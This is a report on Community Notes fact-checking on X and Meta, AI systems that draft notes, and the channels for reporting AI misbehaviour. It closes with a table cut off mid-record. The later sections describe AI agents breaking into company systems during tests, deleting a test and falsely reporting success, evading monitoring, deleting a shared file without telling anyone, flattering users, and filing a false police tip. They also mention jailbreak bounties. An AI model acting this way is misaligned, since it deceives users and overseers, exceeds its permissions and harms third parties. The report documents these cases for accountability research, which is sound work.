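A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026 shows how an easily checked claim can fail to get a note. During the count, the Associated Press's automated feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates. A minute later it added the votes for another group, including 21,870 for Spencer Pratt, the leading conservative. A screenshot taken between the two updates spread as evidence that Pratt had received none of a batch of 24,000 votes. The county's published results showed otherwise. The top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, who served under Trump, reviewed the records and called the claim false.

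DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that repeated the rumour. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the rumour, but X showed none of the 60. The notes had plenty of ratings, so volunteers were not in short supply, but the NoteTracker site classed nearly all of the notes as lacking consensus.

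DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can block a basic fact-check. Raters have usually seen the post, so a note might instead fail because too few of them came from the other side. DiResta thinks this is less likely for posts with millions of views. The public ratings could show which explanation is right by revealing how each side voted.

A small group of partisans could not cast such a veto by voting honestly. In the simplified helpfulness score example given earlier, if everyone on one side approves a note, honest raters can block it only if more than four fifths of the other side refuse to approve it. Refusal on that scale is unlikely for a note about a fake miracle cure or a cryptocurrency scam, where no party has a stake, and DiResta considers notes effective against both. Such refusal is much more likely when a large part of one camp believes that an election was stolen.

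A note can reassure a sceptical reader because people who share that reader's politics have approved it. If X showed notes without that approval, more corrections would appear on divisive posts, but the readers who most need persuading would have less reason to believe them. X could also ask experts to decide when raters are deadlocked, though many of the same readers distrust experts. DiResta favours using notes alongside professional fact-checking, which at least puts a correction on record somewhere.

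The case also bears on Tang's claim that the public can detect when AI systems go wrong. Contributors detected the false claim, checked it against the county's records and wrote dozens of notes correcting it, but the rule for judging notes kept everyone else from seeing them.

### How few bad-faith raters it takes

Researchers can't easily measure manipulation on the real system, since they don't know which raters are sincere. For their test of X's code on invented ratings, Truong and colleagues generated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave every note a true level of helpfulness, and distributed about 1.8 million ratings in the same uneven pattern as on X. They measured two main kinds of error:

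- The suppression rate is the share of helpful notes that the algorithm hides.
- The pollution rate is the share of shown notes that are in fact unhelpful.

When all 2,000 raters in the test judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and only 7% of the notes it showed were unhelpful. But most people on X rate only a tiny fraction of the notes. With ratings that sparse, both error rates rose to between 30% and 40%, even when nobody was polarised or dishonest. The share of helpful notes that were hidden exceeded 80% when raters differed widely in leniency, and the share of shown notes that were unhelpful reached almost 80% when the notes were highly polarised.

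The pollution figures make the problem look worse than it is, because a note counts as unhelpful even if its true score is only slightly below the threshold. In the favourable case, most of the errors were near misses, and the notes shown were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared. The suppression figures are more worrying. They suggest that many good notes on X stay hidden just because too few people, or the wrong mix of people, rated them.

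Truong and colleagues then added raters who marked down any note they thought helpful enough to appear. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the system hid every helpful note and showed only unhelpful ones.

The collapse is sudden because of the filter that removes raters who often disagree with the algorithm's verdicts. While saboteurs are few, their ratings conflict with the verdicts and the filter catches many of them. Once they reach about 12%, they begin to change the verdicts, so their ratings match the outcome and the filter no longer flags them as unreliable.

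A group that wants to protect one political side would mark down only the helpful notes that lean the other way. In the simulation, about 20% of raters could hide every note they targeted without affecting the others. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a group making up as few as 5% of raters could hide 90% of the targeted notes. The share of targeted notes that appeared dropped from about 20% to 1%, so a sudden fall in notes of one kind could serve as a warning. But such an attack also makes the algorithm worse at placing notes on the political spectrum, which makes the fall harder to see.

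These thresholds may not hold on X, because the simulated raters follow simple rules and the simulation omits some of the safeguards that X has added to the core algorithm. It is also unclear how many people would sabotage notes month after month. Twelve per cent of X's raters would be well over 100,000 people. But an organiser needs far fewer to target a single note, as when the owner of a Telegram channel asked subscribers to vote one down.

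Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated accounts could also fake agreement on poor notes. X, which employs several of the researchers, has added defences against this.

### Meta's notes are numerous but aimed elsewhere

Meta's system published few notes in the months after it began in March 2025. Its contributors had written about 15,000 notes by that July, but Truong and colleagues report that Meta published only around 6% of notes, which would be roughly 900. Output has grown a great deal since. When Meta announced its Latin American tests in September 2026, it stated that Community Notes in the United States produced twice as many notes a day as its former fact-checking programme had produced fact-checks.

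Mantzarlis accepts that this may be true but found that the notes rarely appear on the posts that professionals would have checked. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP had debunked carried a note. The uncorrected posts included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time.

The comparison is limited because AFP chooses what to check, so it leaves out useful corrections that volunteers make to other false posts. AFP also takes part in Meta's professional programme outside the United States, so it has a stake in how the two systems compare. Still, the gap between 3.0% on Instagram and 20.5% on X is large, and AFP's choice of subjects is unlikely to explain all of it, since both figures are based on AFP fact-checks.

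*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers the midterms using 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. Mantzarlis could collect them only because a Meta page that displays about 40 recent notes also exposed a feed that seemed to contain all the notes from the previous 24 hours. He collected about 210 a day, close to the average of 240 that Meta gave him, so the collection is probably nearly complete.

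About a quarter of the notes concerned American politics. This share is approximate because a language model classified the notes, and Mantzarlis agreed with it in 90% of the cases he checked. Some notes corrected politicians, which Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to do. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks. The daily number of notes is therefore a poor measure of how many false claims Meta's users have corrected.

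The feed contained only notes that had passed, so outsiders could not use it to find accurate notes that Meta's raters had blocked. DiResta could find the 60 hidden notes about Los Angeles because X also publishes rejected and unresolved notes. If notes were hidden in the same way on Facebook, outsiders would see only a post without a note.

### The Oversight Board's conditions for expansion abroad

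In March 2026, the Oversight Board advised Meta to keep notes out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict. The advice was part of a wider opinion that Meta had requested before expanding the system beyond the United States. The Board also concluded that notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times. Because Meta funds the Board, its criticism of a policy Meta had already adopted in the United States is more credible.

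The evidence from X supports both points. A crisis produces new rumours quickly, and notes tend to arrive after most of the sharing. Conflict also divides people over basic facts, where raters most often fail to agree. Truong and colleagues found that their results held for simulated systems of different sizes, so the effect depends on the share of bad-faith raters rather than their number. Among a million raters, 12% is 120,000 people, but in a country with only 1,000 raters it is 120, which a government or armed group could find far more easily.

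The Board also held Meta to a promise to publish data "on par" with X's. Mantzarlis reports that the Board took this to cover the full text of notes and the places they relate to, each note's ratings and status history, user enrolment, and users' requests for notes. With those records, researchers in a new country could look for the warning signs Truong and colleagues describe, such as a sudden drop in notes that favour one side. They could also tell whether a false post has no note because nobody wrote one or because raters could not agree.

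Meta started its Latin American tests six months later. In November, it still published no data except the page of recent notes, which left out the notes from those tests. Meta declined to tell Mantzarlis what else it planned to share.

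## What happened when AI began writing the notes

Notes on X tend to arrive late and miss most false posts, partly because people have to find time to research and write them. Language models can do that work in minutes. In June 2025 Li and colleagues proposed letting AI note writers submit notes alongside people, with only people rating them. X announced such a system the following month and admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025.

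### People and programs write, but only people rate

Li and colleagues argued that trust in Community Notes comes from the people who evaluate the notes, so who drafts them matters much less. Under their proposal, all notes enter one pool and go through the same bridging algorithm. They expected AI and human writers to complement each other. A model can quickly combine what others have already published, while people cope better with breaking news, niche subjects and posts that depend on how readers will interpret them. Volunteers had also used notes in ways the designers never planned, such as warning about scams and crediting the original creator of a copied post.

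Li and colleagues foresaw other dangers besides polished but misleading notes. Programs could submit more notes than people have time to rate. Human writers might lose interest once programs wrote most of the notes, and raters might leave with them. To reduce the raters' workload, Li and colleagues suggested grouping near-identical notes and asking people to rate only a few distinct ones. Another idea was to have one model argue against a note and another defend it while the rater watches. This comes from research on "scalable oversight", the study of how to help people supervise AI systems that may surpass them.

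### Entry tests and quotas

Anyone can register an AI note writer with a verified phone number, an email address and an X account that does not already contribute notes. The program then has to pass a test based on its 50 most recent trial notes. X's Community Notes team, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, described the three requirements:

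- At least 95% of the notes must contain links that work.
- An automated classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98% of them.
- A second model scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of shown notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

None of these requirements establishes that a note is true. A program could pass by writing calm, relevant notes with working links, even if the notes were false. The test mainly keeps out careless work, and raters have to catch the other bad notes. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the test, 32 had gone on to publish notes, and 19 of those were still active.

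After entry, an account's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of shown notes minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes. If 14 of an account's 100 recent notes were shown and 4 were rated unhelpful, its hit rate is 10%.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

New accounts start at 10 notes a day. If raters find 8 of an account's last 10 notes with a verdict unhelpful, its quota drops to two. The standard is high compared with what people achieve. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% appear and 9.0% are rated unhelpful. The difference, 1.4%, is the hit rate, and an AI account with that record would get the minimum of five notes a day.

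X also controls which posts the programs can write about. Users put posts into a feed by requesting a note or by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests. The largest has more than 24,000, and one indirect sign of doubt, such as a question to Grok, is enough to include a post. Only accounts with a good record can use the largest feed, where the median post is about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the smallest. Programs that do well can therefore publish more notes and start on each post earlier.

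### Most drafts never reach a rater

*World's First AI Community Note* (2025), by the independent developer Nathan Young, describes an early AI note writer. The program sends each post for which a note was requested to a search model, which returns a summary with sources. A second model drafts a note. The program then opens the linked page to check that it supports the note, because language models often invent web addresses. The first version published too many mediocre notes, so Young added filters for sarcastic posts, trivial corrections and notes claiming that something had not happened. The model tended to make such claims after seeing only a few search results.

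X's own program, the Community Writer, does the same work on a much larger scale. It begins by predicting whether a post is likely to earn a shown note, using the post's content, its popularity and the author's history. In the largest feed, this step discards about 83% of posts. Two versions of Grok, one of which X trained further on Community Notes data, then research the remaining posts and either draft a note or decline. Several checks follow:

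- One model predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful.
- Another compares it with 100 recent shown notes and 100 recent failures, to avoid repeating a mistake.
- A third compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages, to catch notes that rely on the wrong picture or video.

After publishing a note, the Community Writer checks its ratings every minute. It can delete the note after as few as three ratings if the note seems likely to fail.

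Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts, a figure that counts a post again each time the program returned to it. It submitted about 40,000, and X showed about 3,600. The filters save volunteers a lot of reading, but they also remove some good candidates. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts that received a shown note from a human writer. After the first filter, 55.8% remained.

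Most of the filters predict whether raters will approve a note, and the screenshot check is the main one that tests the evidence. If raters share a mistaken belief, a program that learns from their past decisions will tend to submit notes that fit that belief.

### Why success rates range from 1.5% to 88.8%

The R Street Institute studied 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker (2026) got the opposite result in a smaller field test, reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The table adds June figures for X's own program, calculated from Miller and colleagues' published counts.

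| What the rate measures | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes that X showed (R Street) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of notes with a verdict that X showed (R Street) | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Share shown in one field test (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Share of submissions shown, counting deleted notes (Community Writer) | 9.1% | – |
| Share of drafts shown (Community Writer) | 1.5% | – |

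The share of all notes is the best guide to how often a note reaches readers, but it is a poor measure of whether AI or people write better notes. AI note writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post, including those that hardly anyone sees and whose notes never get enough ratings to be shown.

Li and Bakker's test reduces this problem but puts the AI notes at a disadvantage, because their program had to wait until enough users had questioned a post. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written two thirds of the human notes before the AI note arrived. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the algorithm's penalties hold down the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes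 then scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 for helpfulness against 0.18 for the human notes.

AI notes had a small advantage over human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings matched 71.0% of the time. The person preferred the AI note in 15.8% of comparisons and the human note in 13.2%. Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes' sources and less likely to call the AI notes argumentative.

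The 88.8% figure leaves out unresolved notes, which made up more than 70% of the AI total. R Street used it to predict that X would show 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, if enough people rated them. The prediction is almost certainly too high. R Street's counts imply that roughly 15,500 other AI notes had enough ratings but were unresolved because their support came mainly from one side. If those count as failures, X showed only 26% of the AI notes that had enough ratings, and at that rate it would show about 1,800 of the 7,040. A writer can also raise its success rate among notes with a verdict by deleting weak notes early, as the Community Writer does.

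The share of drafts that X showed is a weak guide to the quality of the notes people see, because a good filter discards poor drafts. It is more useful for estimating how much drafting each displayed note takes. The Community Writer made about 66 drafts for every note that X showed.

None of the five rates measures accuracy. An AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the false draft note that dated an MSNBC protest video to 2017, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The account was one of the program's most prolific contributors at the time. Another AI note corrected a post about a September 2025 event by stating that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. Raters blocked both notes.

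### Raters' time runs out first

A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X can show it. In June 2026, 54% of unresolved notes had fewer than ten. Writing more notes cannot help those, and it may hurt them if the same volunteers have to divide their attention among more notes.

AI notes have so far taken less of that attention for each note shown. R Street divided the total ratings each group received by the number of its notes that X showed, and found 304 ratings per shown note for AI writers and 908 for people. Part of the difference probably comes from which posts the two groups wrote notes on, which also makes their shares of shown notes hard to compare.

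Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern in June. The Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of shown notes but received only 22% of ratings, so it had nearly four times as many shown notes per rating as other writers did. Early deletion helps because people stop spending time on a note once the program removes it. But it also means that the first three or four raters can get a note removed before people with other views have seen it.

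The programs still waste a lot of volunteers' time. In R Street's data, half of the unfavourable ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the post needed no note. In one case, a program correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes they considered unnecessary, assuming a minute and a half per rating. Li and Bakker found the same weakness on posts that had both AI and human notes, so the choice of posts does not fully explain it.

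X has also tried giving volunteers a larger part in the drafting. Since February 2026, experienced writers have been able to flag a post for a "collaborative note", which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues analysed 211,850 pieces of feedback on these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). The revisions made the notes more helpful, especially when someone challenged the previous draft's main claim. But collaborative notes appeared less often than notes by people or AI alone, and too few people took part. Most were on posts that had no other notes, so they may still add some coverage.

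Overall, AI has increased the supply of corrections. The number of shown notes per day rose by 86% in the year after the first AI note writer joined. Human writers kept contributing, at least at first, with about 60,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to February 2026, while AI output grew from 93 notes to more than 8,000. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a shown note had no note proposed by a human. Some of those posts would otherwise have gone uncorrected, but on others a person may have seen the AI note and decided not to write one.

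### Sources that bots cannot read

DiResta, who had documented the hidden notes about the Los Angeles mayoral election, built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms. It monitors requests about American elections and uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before submission. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta reported that it was surprisingly hard for the bot to get reliable facts.

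Many state and local government websites block automated visitors. An election official may explain an incident on Facebook, where the bot often cannot read the post, so it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the explanation somewhere it can reach. Reading posts on X requires paid access to the platform's data or to Grok. When a rumour is new, there may be nothing to find until someone investigates. For example, a program that searches for published answers could not have explained the Pingtung ballot-box clip until the Taiwan FactCheck Center had traced it.

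A sound draft can still fail to get the ratings it needs to appear. AI note writers wrote some of the hidden notes about Spencer Pratt's votes. DiResta describes the same difficulty with the bot's note on another viral falsehood, that the politician James Talarico was in a mental institution. R Street's figures are somewhat more encouraging, since X showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones. Neutral wording and good sources probably help, but more than four fifths of the AI notes on politics still did not appear.

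The quota makes this worse for anyone who specialises in disputed claims. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes another political bot, whose developer expects it to get a low helpfulness rating because of its subject. On X, a bot with a low hit rate can also write fewer notes a day and has no access to the larger, faster feeds. A developer who wants a high quota would do better to correct miscaptioned videos than claims of election fraud.

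### Who controls the drafts

In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of all shown notes in the first three weeks of the month. It attributed the accounts to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. R Street's study likewise described the most productive AI writers as small operators, often individuals, and used this to argue against state regulation that might burden them, but it also acknowledged that outsiders could not tell who ran the accounts.

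X itself runs the largest AI note-writing accounts. DiResta and Mantzarlis examined them in an October 2026 *Briefing* for Indicator, after Miller and colleagues had published their paper. In September, six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all notes shown. DiResta and Mantzarlis argue that X has taken back much of the power it gave users when it handed them the job of correcting posts. They accept that human raters still have to approve the notes and that X's notes may be better. But they put the accounts' success rate at about 9% when deleted notes are included, which is similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some prolific human writers.

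They think X's main advantages are access and scale. Outsiders have to pay for Grok or for X's data, which X's engineers can use for free, and few volunteers could afford hundreds of thousands of drafts. On posts where the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes, the Community Writer also had the earliest surviving note 60% of the time. Earlier notes usually collect more ratings, which improves their chances.

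Miller and colleagues argue in X's favor. The Community Writer's code is open, and it uses the same public interface, entry test and quotas as any other AI note writer. Users' requests and questions determine which posts enter the feeds. The scoring algorithm treats the Community Writer's notes like everyone else's, and only people's ratings can make a note appear. Human writers also remain important, since 30% of posts with a shown note in June had no note proposed by AI.

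These points answer the charge that X decides which notes to publish, but they don't fully answer the one about power over the drafts, because equal rules give unequal results when one participant has far more money and data. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of writers did not account for operating costs. The rules are also not entirely equal in practice. X forbids outsiders from using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), while the Community Writer uses a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data.

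Note writing was concentrated before AI arrived. The top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of shown notes in 2024, according to Indicator. But those authors chose their subjects separately. When one company writes more than half of the shown notes, a single decision about its filters can change which subjects get corrected across the platform. AI and human writers already tend to flag different problems. In R Street's data, AI notes were about three times as likely as human notes to accuse a post of using manipulated media, while people warned much more about cryptocurrency scams.

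Raters can only judge notes that have been submitted. If X's program avoided posts by a particular politician, each note it submitted could still be accurate and popular with both sides. Detecting the omission would require comparing the notes with all the posts that users had questioned. Open code and data make this check easier, but someone outside X still has to do it.

Distributed AI oversight could have the same problem. Suppose a developer asks the public to judge complaints about its chatbot, and the developer's program drafts most of them. People could vote freely on every complaint and never hear about a fault the program overlooked. Independent groups would need enough access and money to look for faults themselves, including faults the developer would prefer to leave alone.

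Those groups would also need some of the reviewers' time. Programs can produce more complaints than people can read, so any such system needs a filter. A quota based on past approval would reduce spam, but it would favour familiar faults that are easy to confirm. Someone who reports rare or disputed faults might lose the right to submit more. Reviewers could set aside part of their time for newcomers and unusual reports, but they would have to read more complaints that lead nowhere.

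## How outsiders find and report AI misbehaviour today

People outside AI companies report misbehaviour by AI systems, but they have no single place to send a report and often get no answer. If an agent deletes files it was told to leave alone, the user can publish a complaint, tell the developer or, for some kinds of harm, tell a government.

In a 2023 conversation recorded in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with OpenAI*, Tang said that anyone may set up a sensor to measure air pollution, but conversations with language models are private and few people want sensors in them. Tang proposed that trusted intermediaries pool what people choose to share. Without such intermediaries, Tang argued, nobody would learn of dangers they had not thought to look for. Tang also wanted AI developers to borrow from cybersecurity, where practitioners assume that every system has faults and invite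 outsiders to find them.

| Channel | Who may report | Who must respond, and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone who can point to a published account | Nobody | A numbered incident with links to the accounts |
| OECD incident monitor | Mainly journalists, whose stories software collects | Nobody | A short summary written by AI |
| Bug bounties | Outside researchers, sometimes only by invitation | The developer, on its own terms | Often nothing |
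| Flaw disclosure (a proposal) | Anyone who follows the testing rules | Developers that join | The flaw, after developers have had time to fix it |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must, and the public may | The state must review developers' reports but not the public's | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |

### Public archives depend on the press

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive that began in 2020, collects published accounts of harm or near harm involving AI, so the user with the missing files would first have to write about the loss publicly or interest a journalist in it. Editors check each submission and either add it to an existing incident or open a new one. They name the developer and the organisation that used the system, so readers can look up a company's record.

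Incident 1627, for example, groups 16 reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Another incident, in which several language models allegedly endorsed suicide to a person venting about their mental health, has one report. The number of reports reflects press interest and is a poor measure of how serious an incident was.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. Software gathers news stories, and a language model summarises each event and explains why it counts as an incident (harm occurred) or a hazard (harm was plausible). One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations between April and July 2026. On 9 September Anthropic announced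 that it had found a fourth case, from January. The monitor could not have included that case earlier because nobody outside the company had reported it.

Both archives help researchers and regulators look for patterns across companies. They are much less useful to the person who reports a fault, because developers don't have to reply to an entry or fix the problem it describes.

### Bug bounties mostly look for other faults

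A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find faults and report them privately. OpenAI started one in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000. It excluded reports about the content of its models' answers, saying that such problems are rarely separate bugs that can be fixed directly, and sent people to a feedback form instead. Under those rules, someone could earn a reward for finding a way to read strangers' chats, but probably not for reporting that an agent had deleted the wrong files.

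Some later bounties cover model behaviour, though only parts of it. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited participants up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards on many dangerous subjects. A bounty like this rewards people for making a model misbehave, so it is less likely to catch misbehaviour that nobody provoked.

Bounty hunters usually agree to keep a fault secret at least until the company has fixed it. Secrecy is sensible for a working jailbreak, but it means the next person who finds the same fault has nowhere to look it up. Rewards also attract worthless reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after AI-written reports of imaginary faults took up too much of their time.

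### A proposed system for flaw disclosure

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader system modelled on how security researchers report software faults. Reporters would first fill in a standard form with the system and its version, what happened, how to reproduce it, which policy it breaks and whom it could hurt. Developers would accept reports about any kind of flaw and promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. At present, a researcher who probes a model can break the company's terms of use and lose their account.

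The proposal also includes a coordination centre. If one company's agent deletes protected files, agents from other companies may do the same, but those companies won't learn of the problem from a private report to the first. The centre would send the report to every developer that might be affected and help decide when to publish the details. Security researchers often give a company 90 days before publishing. For a flaw in a model's behaviour, the wait might need to be longer if the fix requires retraining, or much shorter if people are already getting hurt.

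Developers would not have to join, and the centre would be hard to run even if they did. Its collection of working attacks would make it a target for thieves, and it would need enough staff to sort serious reports from the kind that overwhelmed curl. Flaws are also harder to reproduce than in ordinary software, because a model can respond differently to the same instruction. Still, the centre is the only one of these channels designed to send an outsider's report of ordinary misbehaviour to everyone who could act on it.

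### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

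The law also requires the office to give members of the public a way to report such incidents. Anyone using it supplies the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model, which an outsider will seldom know.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or tampers with them, and death or injury results.
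- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves this term for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

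Deleted files do not qualify unless they lead to something far worse. Even when an incident qualifies, the public has only a weak way to report it. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and it does not have to reply to the sender. Employees who work on these risks have a better route, because the largest developers must let them raise concerns anonymously and update them every month.

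The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. So as of December 2026, outsiders had no official count of the reports received in the law's first year, or of how many came from the public.

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Both systems reasonably put the duty on the company that has the records. But the deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs will have little to report.

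### What users can add to a transcript

To find faults earlier, outsiders need to see users' conversations with AI. MonitrLLM, an open-source browser extension, lets people donate theirs. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) designed it because researchers often can't tell what a user wanted from a transcript alone, and can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user got it.

After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user clicks the extension and fills in five fields: a description, the purpose, how it went, a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5, and a link to the whole conversation. The system fetches the transcript and stores it with the answers. Users can delete their reports later, and a community that sets up its own copy can change the questions.

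In a two-week pilot, 26 students at an American university submitted 206 reports. Twelve were unusable because their links no longer worked. Two researchers read the remaining 194 and counted a conversation as a failure only when the student's comments or rating indicated that it had not achieved its purpose.

The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 conversations, or about 23%, failed. The most common problem was that ChatGPT misunderstood the request. Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues take this as a sign that long conversations often reflect difficulty rather than enthusiasm, although students may also have asked more follow-ups on harder tasks.

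One student sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation 4 and called it helpful, but said about a tenth of it was inaccurate. The transcript and the rating would not have revealed this problem.

The pilot was small, and the students chose which conversations to report, so 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails. Users are much better at judging whether a task got done than whether an answer was true, so even a larger sample would miss factual errors. The researchers found only seven conversations in which factual errors were the main failure, and they consider this a minimum because a student who believed a wrong answer had no reason to complain.

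Researchers can find some of what users miss by reading records of an agent's actions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reported on 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, drawn from a public dataset and from the agents used at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set. A user who read only the agent's summary would probably have been satisfied. But these sessions either belonged to the researchers or came from people who had agreed to share them, and coding agents keep unusually complete records of their actions.

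### Testing models without waiting for complaints

Outsiders can also set the tasks themselves. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. It launched with results for 78 model releases on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. An agent deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. This resembles the case of the deleted files, except that here someone was watching and no real team lost anything.

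| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The ranking near the top is uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not differ much from the models ranked next to it. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

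Gray Swan publishes the results for anyone to reuse and accepts reports of errors. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. It has a written policy on such conflicts of interest.

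The public takes part through contests to break a model's safeguards. Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. In one of its tallies, 1,179 of 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. As with Cofacts, anyone can join, but a minority of participants produce the results.

Tests show what a model tends to do in the situations the testers thought of, but they can't show that a particular agent did something harmful on a particular day. Tests can also go wrong. The AI Incident Database lists a case in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly took unsanctioned actions on the live internet while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing them.

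### ChatGPT's flattery

In April 2025 the public quickly detected that an OpenAI model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts. OpenAI gave its own account of the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. |
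| 25–27 April | Users post screenshots of ChatGPT praising foolish plans and endorsing harmful decisions. |
| 27 April | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admits on X that the model has become too flattering. That night the company changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version. |
| 29 April | The previous version is back for all free users, and OpenAI publishes a first explanation. |

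OpenAI had largely missed the fault before release, although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so it released the model.

The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. People may enjoy praise in a single conversation, where they give their ratings, but still object when public screenshots show hundreds of strangers receiving the same praise for bad ideas. No incident database or bug bounty played a noticeable part.

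### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second case began on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's form as if it might have information about a real case, then submitted it.

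Anthropic found this and similar problems in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

| When | What happened |
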